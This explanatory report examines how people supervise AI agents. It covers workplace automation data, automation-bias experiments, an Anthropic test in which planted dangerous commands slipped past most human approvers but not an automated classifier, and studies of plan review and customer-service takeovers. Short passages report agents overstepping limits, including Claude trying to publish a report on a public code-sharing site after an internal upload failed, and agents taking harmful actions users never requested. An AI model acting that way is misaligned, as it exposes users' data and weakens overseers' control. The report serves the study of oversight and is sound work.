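Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal work records and messages and grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 items. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation. The result weights tasks by the human working time they represent, so it measures something different from the decision shares in Claude Code sessions. For example, a person who writes one broad instruction may make most of the planning decisions in a task that Claude leads.

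At this scale, people cannot read much of what agents do. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 actions before they took effect. Another system checked completed work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week. People reviewed about 50 of these, the ones with the highest priority, or about one in 2,000. The manager in the earlier invented example reviewed a far larger share, a fifth of all output.

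Outsiders have had only a limited view of these changes. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But the assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The assessment lends some support to the claim that agents have sped up the work, but it does not establish how much of the decision-making people still do.

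### More review, fewer questions and wider jobs

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review now limits the pace of work at Anthropic because Claude produces so much more code. The company compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If writing code took 60 per cent of a project's time and reviewing it took 40 per cent, instant writing would make the project only 2.5 times as fast, assuming the amount of code stayed the same. If faster writing leads to twice as much code and every line gets the same review, reviewers will need twice as many hours.

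The economic models of verification predict this growth in checking. A programmer who used to write code and now reads an agent's code has moved to a later stage of the process, even if they also write the agent's instructions.

Specialists may have fewer questions to answer. At OpenAI, several teams that held office hours to help researchers with failed experiments noticed attendance falling in 2026, and one team stopped holding them and worked on improving its systems instead. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined. Agents appear to have solved some of the problems that, in Garicano's model of hierarchies, workers would have passed up to experts. OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel run by people, but this evidence comes from one company with unusually good access to agents.

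Some jobs have become broader without becoming more senior. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that every department at the company now uses Codex as its main AI tool, and that legal, finance and recruiting switched to it around April 2026. Engineering or coding made up more than a quarter of the work that staff in business functions did with Codex. A finance analyst who once asked an engineer to build a data tool may now direct an agent to build it. Managers then no longer have to arrange the engineer's time, but the analyst has more operational work to oversee.

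People outside the company have also begun to delegate larger pieces of work. In May 2026, about 70 per cent of sampled individual Codex users made at least one request that would take a person more than an hour, and about 26 per cent made one that would take more than eight hours. An AI model estimated these times from the transcripts, and OpenAI describes them as directional rather than exact. Because a single long request is enough for a user to be counted, the figures measure how many people have tried delegating long tasks, not how much of their work they delegate this way.

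### Fewer managers or larger teams

In October 2024 Gartner, a research and advisory firm, predicted that through 2026 a fifth of organisations would use AI to flatten their structures and eliminate more than half of their middle-management positions. If those organisations were of average size and each cut exactly half of its middle managers, these cuts would reduce the total number of middle managers by 10 per cent.

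Measured declines have been smaller. Live Data Technologies, which tracks job changes, found that US public companies had about 6 per cent fewer middle managers in spring 2025 than in spring 2022, *The Wall Street Journal* reported. That figure includes cuts made for any reason. Unless AI caused at least two-thirds of them, meeting the forecast would have required bigger cuts in the following year and a half than in the previous three years. The count covers only listed American companies and stops well before the end of 2026, so it cannot rule out the forecast, but it is little evidence that AI was already replacing middle managers on that scale.

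The managers who remain seem to supervise more people than before. In surveys of American employees by the polling company Gallup, the average number of people reporting to a manager rose from 10.9 in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025. A manager who divides the same hours among the larger team has about a tenth less time for each person. But the average could have risen because a few managers took on very large teams. Larger teams are also not evidence that AI has made supervision easier, since firms may just be asking managers to do more.

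Large companies may cut managers for reasons other than AI. In September 2024, Amazon told its divisions to raise the ratio of individual contributors (staff who manage nobody) to managers by at least 15 per cent by the end of March 2025. A 15 per cent rise would mean about 13 per cent fewer managers if the number of individual contributors stayed the same. The chief executive, Andy Jassy, argued that extra layers of management had slowed decisions, and did not give AI as the reason.

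In 2025 Google told staff that it had removed more than a third of its managers of small teams, many of whom stayed on as individual contributors. Where managers stay on like this, the hierarchy gets flatter and some of them move downstream, from managing back to doing the work.

### What AI had to do with it

Research on earlier kinds of AI found a link between AI investment and flatter firms. *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2023) used résumés and job advertisements to follow American firms through the 2010s. Firms that invested more in AI later had a larger share of junior staff and smaller shares of middle managers and senior staff. The AI of that period mostly made predictions from data, and firms had to hire specialists to build it. The link doesn't show that AI replaced managers, because a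 growing firm that recruits many young engineers will become more junior even if AI takes over no management work.

*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger causal evidence. GitHub, which hosts software projects, gave leading open-source developers free access to its AI programming assistant, Copilot. The study compared developers just above the threshold for free access with those just below it, who should otherwise be similar. Access raised coding's share of developers' activity by about 12 per cent and lowered project management's share by about 25 per cent.

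The result suggests that an AI tool can reduce the need to coordinate, since developers worked more on their own. They spent the freed time on coding. Copilot at that stage mainly suggested code as a person typed, so it made coding more productive but still needed a programmer to do it. An agent that writes the code itself could instead reduce the time people spend coding, and the shift from fixing code to operating software in Claude Code sessions hints that it may. Neither dataset follows the same people from one kind of tool to the other.

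Payroll records, which are better evidence of employment than managers' opinions, suggest changes at the bottom of the hierarchy. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) analysed records from ADP, a large American payroll company. After generative AI spread, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to it fell by more than a tenth relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

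If firms hire fewer juniors and keep their managers, each manager will supervise fewer people. That would match the temporary narrowing of spans in the model by Xu and colleagues. In Gallup's data, however, average spans have widened in recent years, probably largely for other reasons.

Several factors other than AI could explain the decline in middle managers. Companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and rising interest rates from 2022 made growth more expensive to finance. The decline that Live Data Technologies measured began in the spring of 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT in November. A firm can remove a layer of management to reduce its wage bill without any software to replace it, and may prefer to tell investors that AI made the cut possible.

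Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't will not separate these causes, partly because managers help decide which firms use it. An ambitious manager might introduce AI agents and cut a layer of supervisors in the same year, without either change causing the other. Economists have begun to study managers' influence on AI adoption, for example in *Organizational Transmission of AI* and the Institute for Fiscal Studies working paper *Managers as gatekeepers in the age of AI*.

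A better test would follow similar teams within one company that received agents at different times, and record the number of managers, the hours they spent on each kind of task and where those who left went. It would also need data from 2026, because lawyers and recruiters at OpenAI adopted agents as their main AI tool only in the spring of that year, and the Live Data Technologies and Gallup data on manager numbers and team sizes are from before then.

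## How well do people catch the errors of automated systems?

The earlier arithmetic about managers and agents rests on the assumption that a review catches every error in the work it covers. Psychologists have tested versions of that assumption since the 1940s, first on people watching dials and later on doctors, recruiters and programmers. In most of these experiments people miss some errors, from a few per cent to more than four-fifths of them. Much seems to depend on how rare the errors are, what else people have to do at the time, and whether they see the machine's answer before forming their own.

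### Supervisory control

Engineers call the job of overseeing an automated system supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, trace the term to a comparison with an office. A supervisor gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary form. A computer that runs a chemical plant or flies an aircraft can take the place of the staff. The supervisor's work then follows a cycle of five steps, which apply equally well to the invoice desk:

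- Planning means deciding what the computer should handle and when it should stop. The manager decides which invoices the agents may match.
- Instructing means turning the plan into commands. The manager writes down the order of priority and the spending limits.
- Monitoring means watching normal operation and making small adjustments. The manager samples finished matches.
- Intervening means breaking into the automatic process to stop a task or deal with an emergency. The manager halts an agent that keeps matching invoices to the wrong orders.
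- Learning means using the experience to plan better. The manager rewrites the rule that misled the agent.

In the short essay *Automation*, Sheridan adds diagnosis as a separate function between monitoring and intervening, because someone who notices a fault still has to find its cause.

Supervisors plan and instruct before operations begin, then monitor and intervene once they are under way. A person can be good at one half of this work and poor at the other. Sheridan and Hennessy also observed that a supervisor of a complex, partly autonomous system cannot be aware of everything happening in it, so the system has to alert the supervisor to conditions that may need attention. If it doesn't, the supervisor has to notice the problem unaided.

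### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a plant can make the operator's job harder. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate every task they can and leave operators the rest. Operators must also check that the system is working and take over when it isn't.

People are bad at noticing failures when failures are rare. Bainbridge cites the vigilance studies of Norman Mackworth, who had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. Even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the basic monitoring, but then somebody must notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers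 without noticing what they are.

The second duty is difficult because the operator usually has to take over when something has already gone wrong, and may by then have lost some skill through lack of practice. The operator also doesn't know the current state of the process. Before automation, some operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. When an agent calls a person back after an hour of unattended work, that person similarly has to catch up on what has happened.

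Bainbridge's third irony is that a company installs an automatic system because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors and works faster, the operator cannot follow its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable.

An AI agent that asks for permission can wait indefinitely for an answer, whereas a chemical reaction continues whether or not the operator is ready. Emergency take-over is therefore less of a problem in most office work than it was in control rooms, but watching for rare failures is still difficult.

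### Vigilance, complacency and bias

Automation complacency is reduced checking of a system because it is usually right. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Vigilance, by contrast, declines with time even when a person has nothing else to do and no particular trust in the machine.

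In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, participants used a simplified flight simulator in which they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the participants were supposed to catch. People whose system was equally reliable throughout missed far more of its failures than people whose system alternated between high and low reliability. People caught the failures well when watching the engine was their only task. They could evidently see the faults, but those with the consistent system had learned to look elsewhere.

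It makes sense to check a reliable system less often than an unreliable one, but a person who stops checking has no way to notice if the system gets worse.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output over contrary evidence. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem that the system did not flag (an error of omission). A related effect is anchoring, in which people who see an answer before forming their own move towards it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

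AI agents make all of these effects likely. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), an agent's user has to pursue their own goal while also giving permissions, checking the agent's choices and foreseeing the consequences. This is more like doing several tasks at once in the flight simulator than doing only one. The agent also proposes its action first, so the user seldom decides independently what it should do.

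### Doctors, cadets and recruiters

Experts are also prone to automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from about 82 per cent to about 46 per cent.

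Another experiment with medical experts found much less harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples was above a threshold, then saw an AI estimate. They changed their answer in 67 of 560 assessments. The AI led them to correct a mistake in 29 of these and to abandon a correct judgement in 38. Under time pressure, they still abandoned correct judgements in about 7 per cent of assessments, but the resulting errors were larger.

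The two results differ less than they appear to, because the 560 assessments include many in which the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. The pathologists also made their own estimates first, which gave them some protection against anchoring. Even so, they changed their estimates for the worse more often than for the better.

Training may help people catch AI errors, but they still miss some. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9 per cent of trials and cadets at the West Point military academy in 3.9 per cent. But the cadets were no more willing than the public to accept correct advice. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases after a 20-hour course on AI, and about 70 per cent chose to consult ChatGPT. Those who received suggestions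 with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received sound ones.

Directing people's attention to doubtful cases seems more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI worked on six cases, three of which came with seriously flawed advice. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each suggestion. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Three other AI models produced the ratings, so the problem of shared blind spots applies here too.

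Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias in ordinary work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies reporting the bias had used paid online participants with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job. That conclusion rests on only seven studies, and the mammogram experiment, which tested practising radiologists, is evidence against it.

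In hiring, a reviewer may find no error in any single case. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose candidates for 16 jobs using simulated AI recommendations. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates without AI or with neutral AI. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants mirrored that preference.

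Because the candidates were equally qualified, a recruiter could defend each individual choice, and the bias appeared only across many choices. Reading every recommendation more carefully would not necessarily have exposed it. To find such errors, someone has to count outcomes across all the decisions, which is a different task from approving them one at a time.

### Anthropic's planted command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large test of people who approve an agent's actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

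The testers caught the dangerous command 13.6 per cent of the time. An automated check, which uses an AI classifier to decide whether each action may go ahead, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and a full breakdown follows from those figures:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
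| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, or about 5 per cent. Requiring approval from both for every action would have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. A human reviewer working in this way adds very little protection beyond such a check.

Testers also performed worse as a session went on. They blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after approving many requests. But some of the drop could be because testers who got through more than 50 prompts were quicker and less careful from the start.

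Anthropic was justifying a product change. From 14 August, new sessions on several of its plans used the automated check by default instead of asking the user to approve each action. The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was under study. A programmer with a live customer database might read more carefully, so the 13.6 per cent figure should not be applied to human oversight in general.

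Records of real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

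An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports a worse result for the automated check, which missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic wrote that the check was no substitute for careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to review such changes themselves. Careful review can therefore be worthwhile, but the planted-command study suggests that few people review carefully when requests keep coming.

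Approval requests often make careful review difficult. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed all actions without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some users therefore approved commands whose effects they had no practical way to judge, though the sample contains only accidents and so cannot show how often review succeeds.

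### Why rare errors wear reviewers down

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove they are careless, because if 99.9 per cent of requests are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 per cent of them. But someone who approves everything without reading it will also be right 99.9 per cent of the time, so an observer couldn't tell the two reviewers apart in an ordinary week.

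To see the scale of the problem, suppose a clerk at the invoice desk spends three minutes checking each finished match, catches 90 per cent of the wrong ones and queries 1 per cent of the correct ones.

| Share of matches that are wrong | Hours of review for each wrong match encountered | Share of the clerk's queries that are justified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1 | 83% |
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 8% |
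| 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 1% |

When one match in 20 is wrong, the clerk finds an error about once an hour, and most queries are justified. When only one in 1,000 is wrong, more than a working week passes between errors, and 11 of every 12 queries are false alarms, which needlessly delay a payment or bother a colleague. The long gaps and the false alarms both lead the clerk to look less closely and query less often.

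A clerk who learns that lesson can cancel out most of an improvement in the agents. In 10,000 matches with an error rate of one in 100, a clerk who catches 90 per cent of the errors lets 10 through. If better agents cut the error rate to one in 1,000 but the clerk's catch rate falls to 14 per cent, close to that of Anthropic's testers, about nine get through. The company then pays almost as many wrong invoices as before, even though the agents make a tenth as many errors. The catch rates are borrowed for illustration, and nobody has measured how quickly a real clerk's attention would fall.

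Planting errors might keep reviewers alert. Bainbridge warned, however, that making the computer fail more often would make operators trust it less. An organisation could avoid this by telling reviewers that some cases are tests and identifying each one afterwards. The tests would also let it measure its reviewers' catch rate, which the manager in the earlier example had to assume.

Requiring people to check everything thoroughly also has drawbacks. Bainbridge cites a study by Arye Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer assistance, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload.

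### Do people judge plans better than single steps?

Claude Code users reject only 3 per cent of single-action requests but 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more. A constructive interpretation is that people have been supervising individual actions when they would do better to supervise plans. A plan arrives once per task, describes the intended work in ordinary language and concerns what the user wants, a subject the user knows about. Reviewing plans also belongs to the planning half of Sheridan's cycle, so people who did it would move to an earlier stage of the work, as the thesis about human roles predicts.

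Some products already reflect this view. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that major agent platforms have moved beyond approve-or-reject prompts. Newer arrangements let people review a plan before the agent carries it out, change a proposed action, or redirect the agent mid-task. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also oversaw agents in several ways, by setting constraints in advance, following the work as it happened, and reviewing the result afterwards.

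However, a high rejection rate doesn't show good judgement. Suppose 20 out of 100 plans have a serious flaw. A reviewer who spots every serious flaw might reject those 20 and another 19 out of personal preference. A reviewer who rejected 39 at random would catch about eight of the flawed ones. Both would have a rejection rate of 39 per cent. Plans may also contain more to object to than single commands do, and a user may reject a sound plan after thinking of a better idea.

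Direct tests give the constructive reading mixed support. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step. Taking part helped people repair imperfect plans and fix errors in execution. But it did not make their trust match the agent's actual results, apparently because wrong plans could look plausible. It also took a lot of mental effort, and for some tasks people's changes made the plan worse.

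*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 12 participants each, in which people checked an agent's finished work. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated the youth price because it could not find it, and only three participants noticed.

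The second experiment compared three ways of presenting the agent's work. When the answer was wrong, people recognised this in 9 of 23 judgements (39 per cent) with a flowchart of the process, 12 of 23 (52 per cent) with a written summary linked to evidence, and 15 of 23 (65 per cent) with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The ranking is tentative because there were few judgements and the tasks differed between displays. Several people explained that they had accepted a wrong answer because the steps leading to it seemed reasonable.

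Errors in an agent's plan can be hard to catch because each step seems reasonable. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around requirements and assumptions, and participants found errors faster with it. But their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

Even a perfect judge of plans would miss errors that arise after the plan is approved. Anthropic describes an incident in which Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when the upload failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped it. The original plan would have deserved approval. Reviewing plans can replace some approvals of single steps, but something still has to check what the agent does when a plan fails.

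Nobody appears to have run the most useful experiment, which would be to plant serious flaws in plans, as Anthropic planted dangerous commands, and count how many of the flaws people catch. The experiment would also need sound plans, so that a reviewer could not score well by rejecting everything.

Plan review may be worth keeping even if people catch few flaws, because it also lets them say what they want. Participants in the aquarium task disagreed about which day's price to use, and two wanted the discount for local residents, which the agent had assumed did not apply. No automated check could have settled those points without asking them. Many participants changed their goal once they saw what the agent had found, so a plan approved at the start would not always have matched what they wanted by the end.

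## How do workers adapt to supervising AI agents?

In August 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba had 302 customer service workers supervise an AI agent on some of their chats and answer the rest themselves. Another 345 workers had no agent. Customers gave lower ratings to the agent's chats, but slightly higher ratings to the chats that its supervisors answered themselves. The experiment followed people in a supervising job for more than two weeks, with real customers and pay, whereas most experiments on missed errors last an hour or two.

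### Customer service with an agent

The experiment in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) took place on Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace. The participants were 647 remote gig workers who handled about three chats at a time. For the first two weeks of August, they all answered every chat themselves. From 15 to 31 August, the agent answered standardised requests for the treated group, whose workers watched those chats through a separate interface while dealing with other customers.

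Workers could take over from the agent whenever they saw fit. Two monitoring programs could also pass them a chat. One checked for frustration in the customer's messages, and the other for requests that had moved beyond what the agent could handle.

The study covers 680,676 chats. Alibaba sorted the chats in both groups into standard and non-standard, so Wang and colleagues could compare the agent's chats with the same kind of chat answered by a person. On standard chats, the agent cut duration by 16.8 per cent and lowered ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within seven days did not clearly change in the main analysis, but it rose by 2.5 percentage points in an analysis by the hour. On the chats that workers answered themselves, duration fell by 1.8 per cent and ratings rose by 0.09 points.

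The gain was much smaller than the loss, but it applied to 94 per cent of the chats, and the average rating across all chats did not change significantly. If both effects stayed the same size, the average rating would start to fall once the agent handled more than about 18 per cent of chats.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to greater attention. When treated workers answered a customer themselves, they switched to other chats less often and spent about six seconds less away from the conversation, a small change against an average of 213 seconds per chat. Pay may also have contributed. Alibaba multiplied workers' pay for non-standard chats by a quality bonus, but paid for standard chats by volume, whether the worker or the agent resolved them. Treated workers therefore had a reason to concentrate on the chats that carried the bonus, and could leave the others to the agent.

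### When a person takes over

People took over from the agent in 65 per cent of its chats. To find out when this helped, Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of those chats with similar ones from the control group. They matched on twelve characteristics, including the type of problem, the worker's past performance and how upset the customer's first message sounded.

| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of chats | Duration | Customers who came back | Rating |
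|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program detected a request beyond the agent's ability | 44% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| A program detected a frustrated or doubtful customer | 9% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| The worker stepped in first | 12% | +9.5% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Nobody stepped in | 35% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

(The durations are differences in logarithms, which Wang and colleagues read as percentages. That works for small changes, but the fall of 64.6 per cent is really about 48 per cent, and the rise of 40.8 per cent is about 50.)

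Workers could make up for the agent's technical limits, though this took some extra time. They did much less well when they took over chats with customers who were already angry. They showed as much empathy in these chats as in other takeovers, but sent fewer messages, averaging 8.9 compared with about 10. They also took the initiative less often, for example by following up without being asked, doing so in 44 per cent of these chats and about 57 per cent of the others.

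Wang and colleagues link the lower effort with learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they expect their efforts to make no difference. Angry customers tended to reach the worker late in the chat, after several failed exchanges with the agent. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative did so earlier, when customers were less upset, and put in about as much effort as in the technical cases.

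Alibaba randomly chose which workers got the agent, but not which chats a person took over, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the overall results. The figure for angry customers probably exaggerates the harm, because angry customers tend to give low ratings whoever serves them. The matched chats started out alike, but the program then selected those in which the customer became frustrated, while many customers in the human chats stayed calm. Workers may also have stepped in early on the chats they thought they could save, so timing may explain only part of the better result.

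Even perfect handling of angry customers would recover little of the overall loss. If customers in all four groups were equally likely to leave a rating, about two-thirds of the loss came from chats in which nobody stepped in, and less than a fifth came from chats that a program passed on because the customer was frustrated. In the chats it finished alone, the agent seems to have solved the problem about as often as a person, but Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked how it communicated. Neither the programs nor the supervisors detected this milder dissatisfaction.

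Alibaba developed the agent in May 2024, and it was weak by the standards of late 2026. A current agent would probably need less technical help and might communicate better, so the percentages would probably differ today. A better model is less likely to fix the timing problem, because a program that waits for signs of anger before transferring customers will still send workers customers who are already angry.

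### Specialist supervisors or mixed jobs

Alibaba had its workers both supervise the agent and serve customers themselves, rather than creating specialist supervisors. Wang and colleagues argue that specialists might notice a customer's frustration sooner and be more willing to step in, but could lose touch with ordinary customer problems and lose some of the skill needed to solve them. Specialists would also spend much of their time with customers the agent had already annoyed.

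Specialisation could concentrate that strain on a few workers. Suppose a service centre receives 10,000 chats a day, each worker can handle 60, and the agent takes the same share of chats as at Alibaba. The monitoring program would pass on about 50 frustrated customers a day. If 167 workers in mixed jobs shared these takeovers, each would handle about one every three days. If six or seven specialists handled them all, each would deal with about eight a day.

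Mixed jobs spread the strain and kept supervisors in touch with ordinary service work. But a supervisor may be busy with another customer while the agent's customer grows impatient. Wang and colleagues suggest training the monitoring program to detect frustration earlier, though a more sensitive program would also interrupt workers over customers who would not have become angry. Their experiment tested only mixed jobs, so it does not show whether specialists have the advantages claimed for them.

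### What experienced users do differently

Programmers often have more choice about how to supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all of Claude's actions in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. They did so in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn lasts from the user's instruction until Claude stops working), compared with 5 per cent for those with around 10 sessions.

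Anthropic interprets its findings as showing that users change how they supervise Claude as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when they see a problem. Users most often interrupted to correct Claude or supply missing technical information (32 per cent of cases), which suggests that many of them were following the work.

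The same figures are compatible with growing complacency. The share of sessions with automatic approval could have doubled because users stopped checking, and users interrupt only for problems they notice. In 17 per cent of cases, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which they could notice without reading its work carefully.

Experienced users may also interrupt more turns because their turns are longer. Anthropic's later study of expertise found 12 actions per instruction for experts and five for novices. If the figures were the same for experienced and new users respectively, interruptions would fall from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions with experience, even though they rose from 5 to 9 per cent of turns. This is only an illustration, since experience and expertise are not the same, but it shows that a higher rate per turn need not mean a higher rate per action.

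Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may have taken on harder tasks, and that the product's default settings at the time required new users to approve each action. The comparison also covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published the study in February had averaged about five a day. The most experienced users were therefore unusually committed.

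Both readings could apply to the same person, who might watch the general direction of the work closely but hardly look at individual commands. Giving up step-by-step approval may weaken oversight only slightly, since testers who had to approve every action missed most of the commands Anthropic planted. Anthropic argues that rules should not require people to approve every action. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the planted-command test supports the conclusion better than the interruption rates do.

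The agent also influences when people supervise it. Claude stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35 per cent of these stops, it offered a choice between approaches. The questions let users make decisions about the plan, but they depend on the agent recognising which choices matter. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

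In a wider sample of Anthropic's business customers, people appeared to be less involved in harder work. An AI classifier found some human involvement in 87 per cent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. These are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

### From pulp mills to coding agents

Shoshana Zuboff described workers' distrust of computers and over-reliance on them in her book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). Operators at pulp mills had checked the pulp directly before computers turned their job into monitoring a screen. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, some operators distrusted the machine they now depended on. Others trusted it so completely that they could not recognise a problem on the mill floor unless it also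 appeared on the screen. The new work required what Zuboff called intellective skills. Burton-Jones lists these in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?* as abstraction, explicit inference and procedural reasoning.

Programmers already worked through a screen, but agents similarly distance them from their material, because they now have to understand code they did not write. For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues observed 19 experienced developers, who each spent about 40 minutes on their own task with their usual agents. The developers then drew diagrams of how they supervised the work, and the researchers used the results to adapt Sheridan's five steps of supervisory control.

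| Sheridan's step | With coding agents | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Plan | The written plan is also the agent's first instruction |
| Instruct | Teach | Only corrections remain as a separate stage |
| Monitor | Monitor, wait, review | Developers watch the agent or leave it running, then check the finished work |
| Intervene | Teach or fix manually | Developers redirect the agent or correct the code themselves |
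| Learn | Update assets | Developers record lessons in files and tools that guide later work |

Waiting is a separate stage because an agent can run for a long time and developers don't always watch it. Some planned another task or started a second agent while they waited, and one mentioned watching YouTube. Review is a separate stage because a plan cannot capture everything a developer wants, and developers notice some gaps only when they see what the agent has built.

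Park and colleagues then used the framework to analyse 102 discussions on Reddit, with almost 13,000 comments. Among 1,114 passages from the first 30 discussions, 366 concerned review, 204 planning and 73 monitoring. These counts suggest that checking finished work is a large part of the job, as the economic models predict. However, they don't measure how developers spend their time, since developers may write most about whatever annoys them.

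Some of the developers tried to reduce that work by putting more effort into the plan, stating what the agent should not build and which files it could change. Others had the agent ask them about missing details before it started. They hoped a better plan would let them leave the agent alone for longer and correct it less often.

Developers also gave some of the supervision to other agents. Some had models from different companies review each other's work because they expected the models to miss different problems. When developers kept repeating a correction, they turned it into a written rule or an automatic check. One preferred automatic checks because they run every time, while an agent can overlook written guidance in a long session.

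Better plans and permanent rules shift human effort from correcting individual results to setting the terms for future ones. But these rules cover how to write code, not what the organisation is for. Park and colleagues didn't measure whether the strategies saved time or prevented errors. Their participants saw Sheridan's framework before drawing their own diagrams, which may have influenced how they divided up the work.

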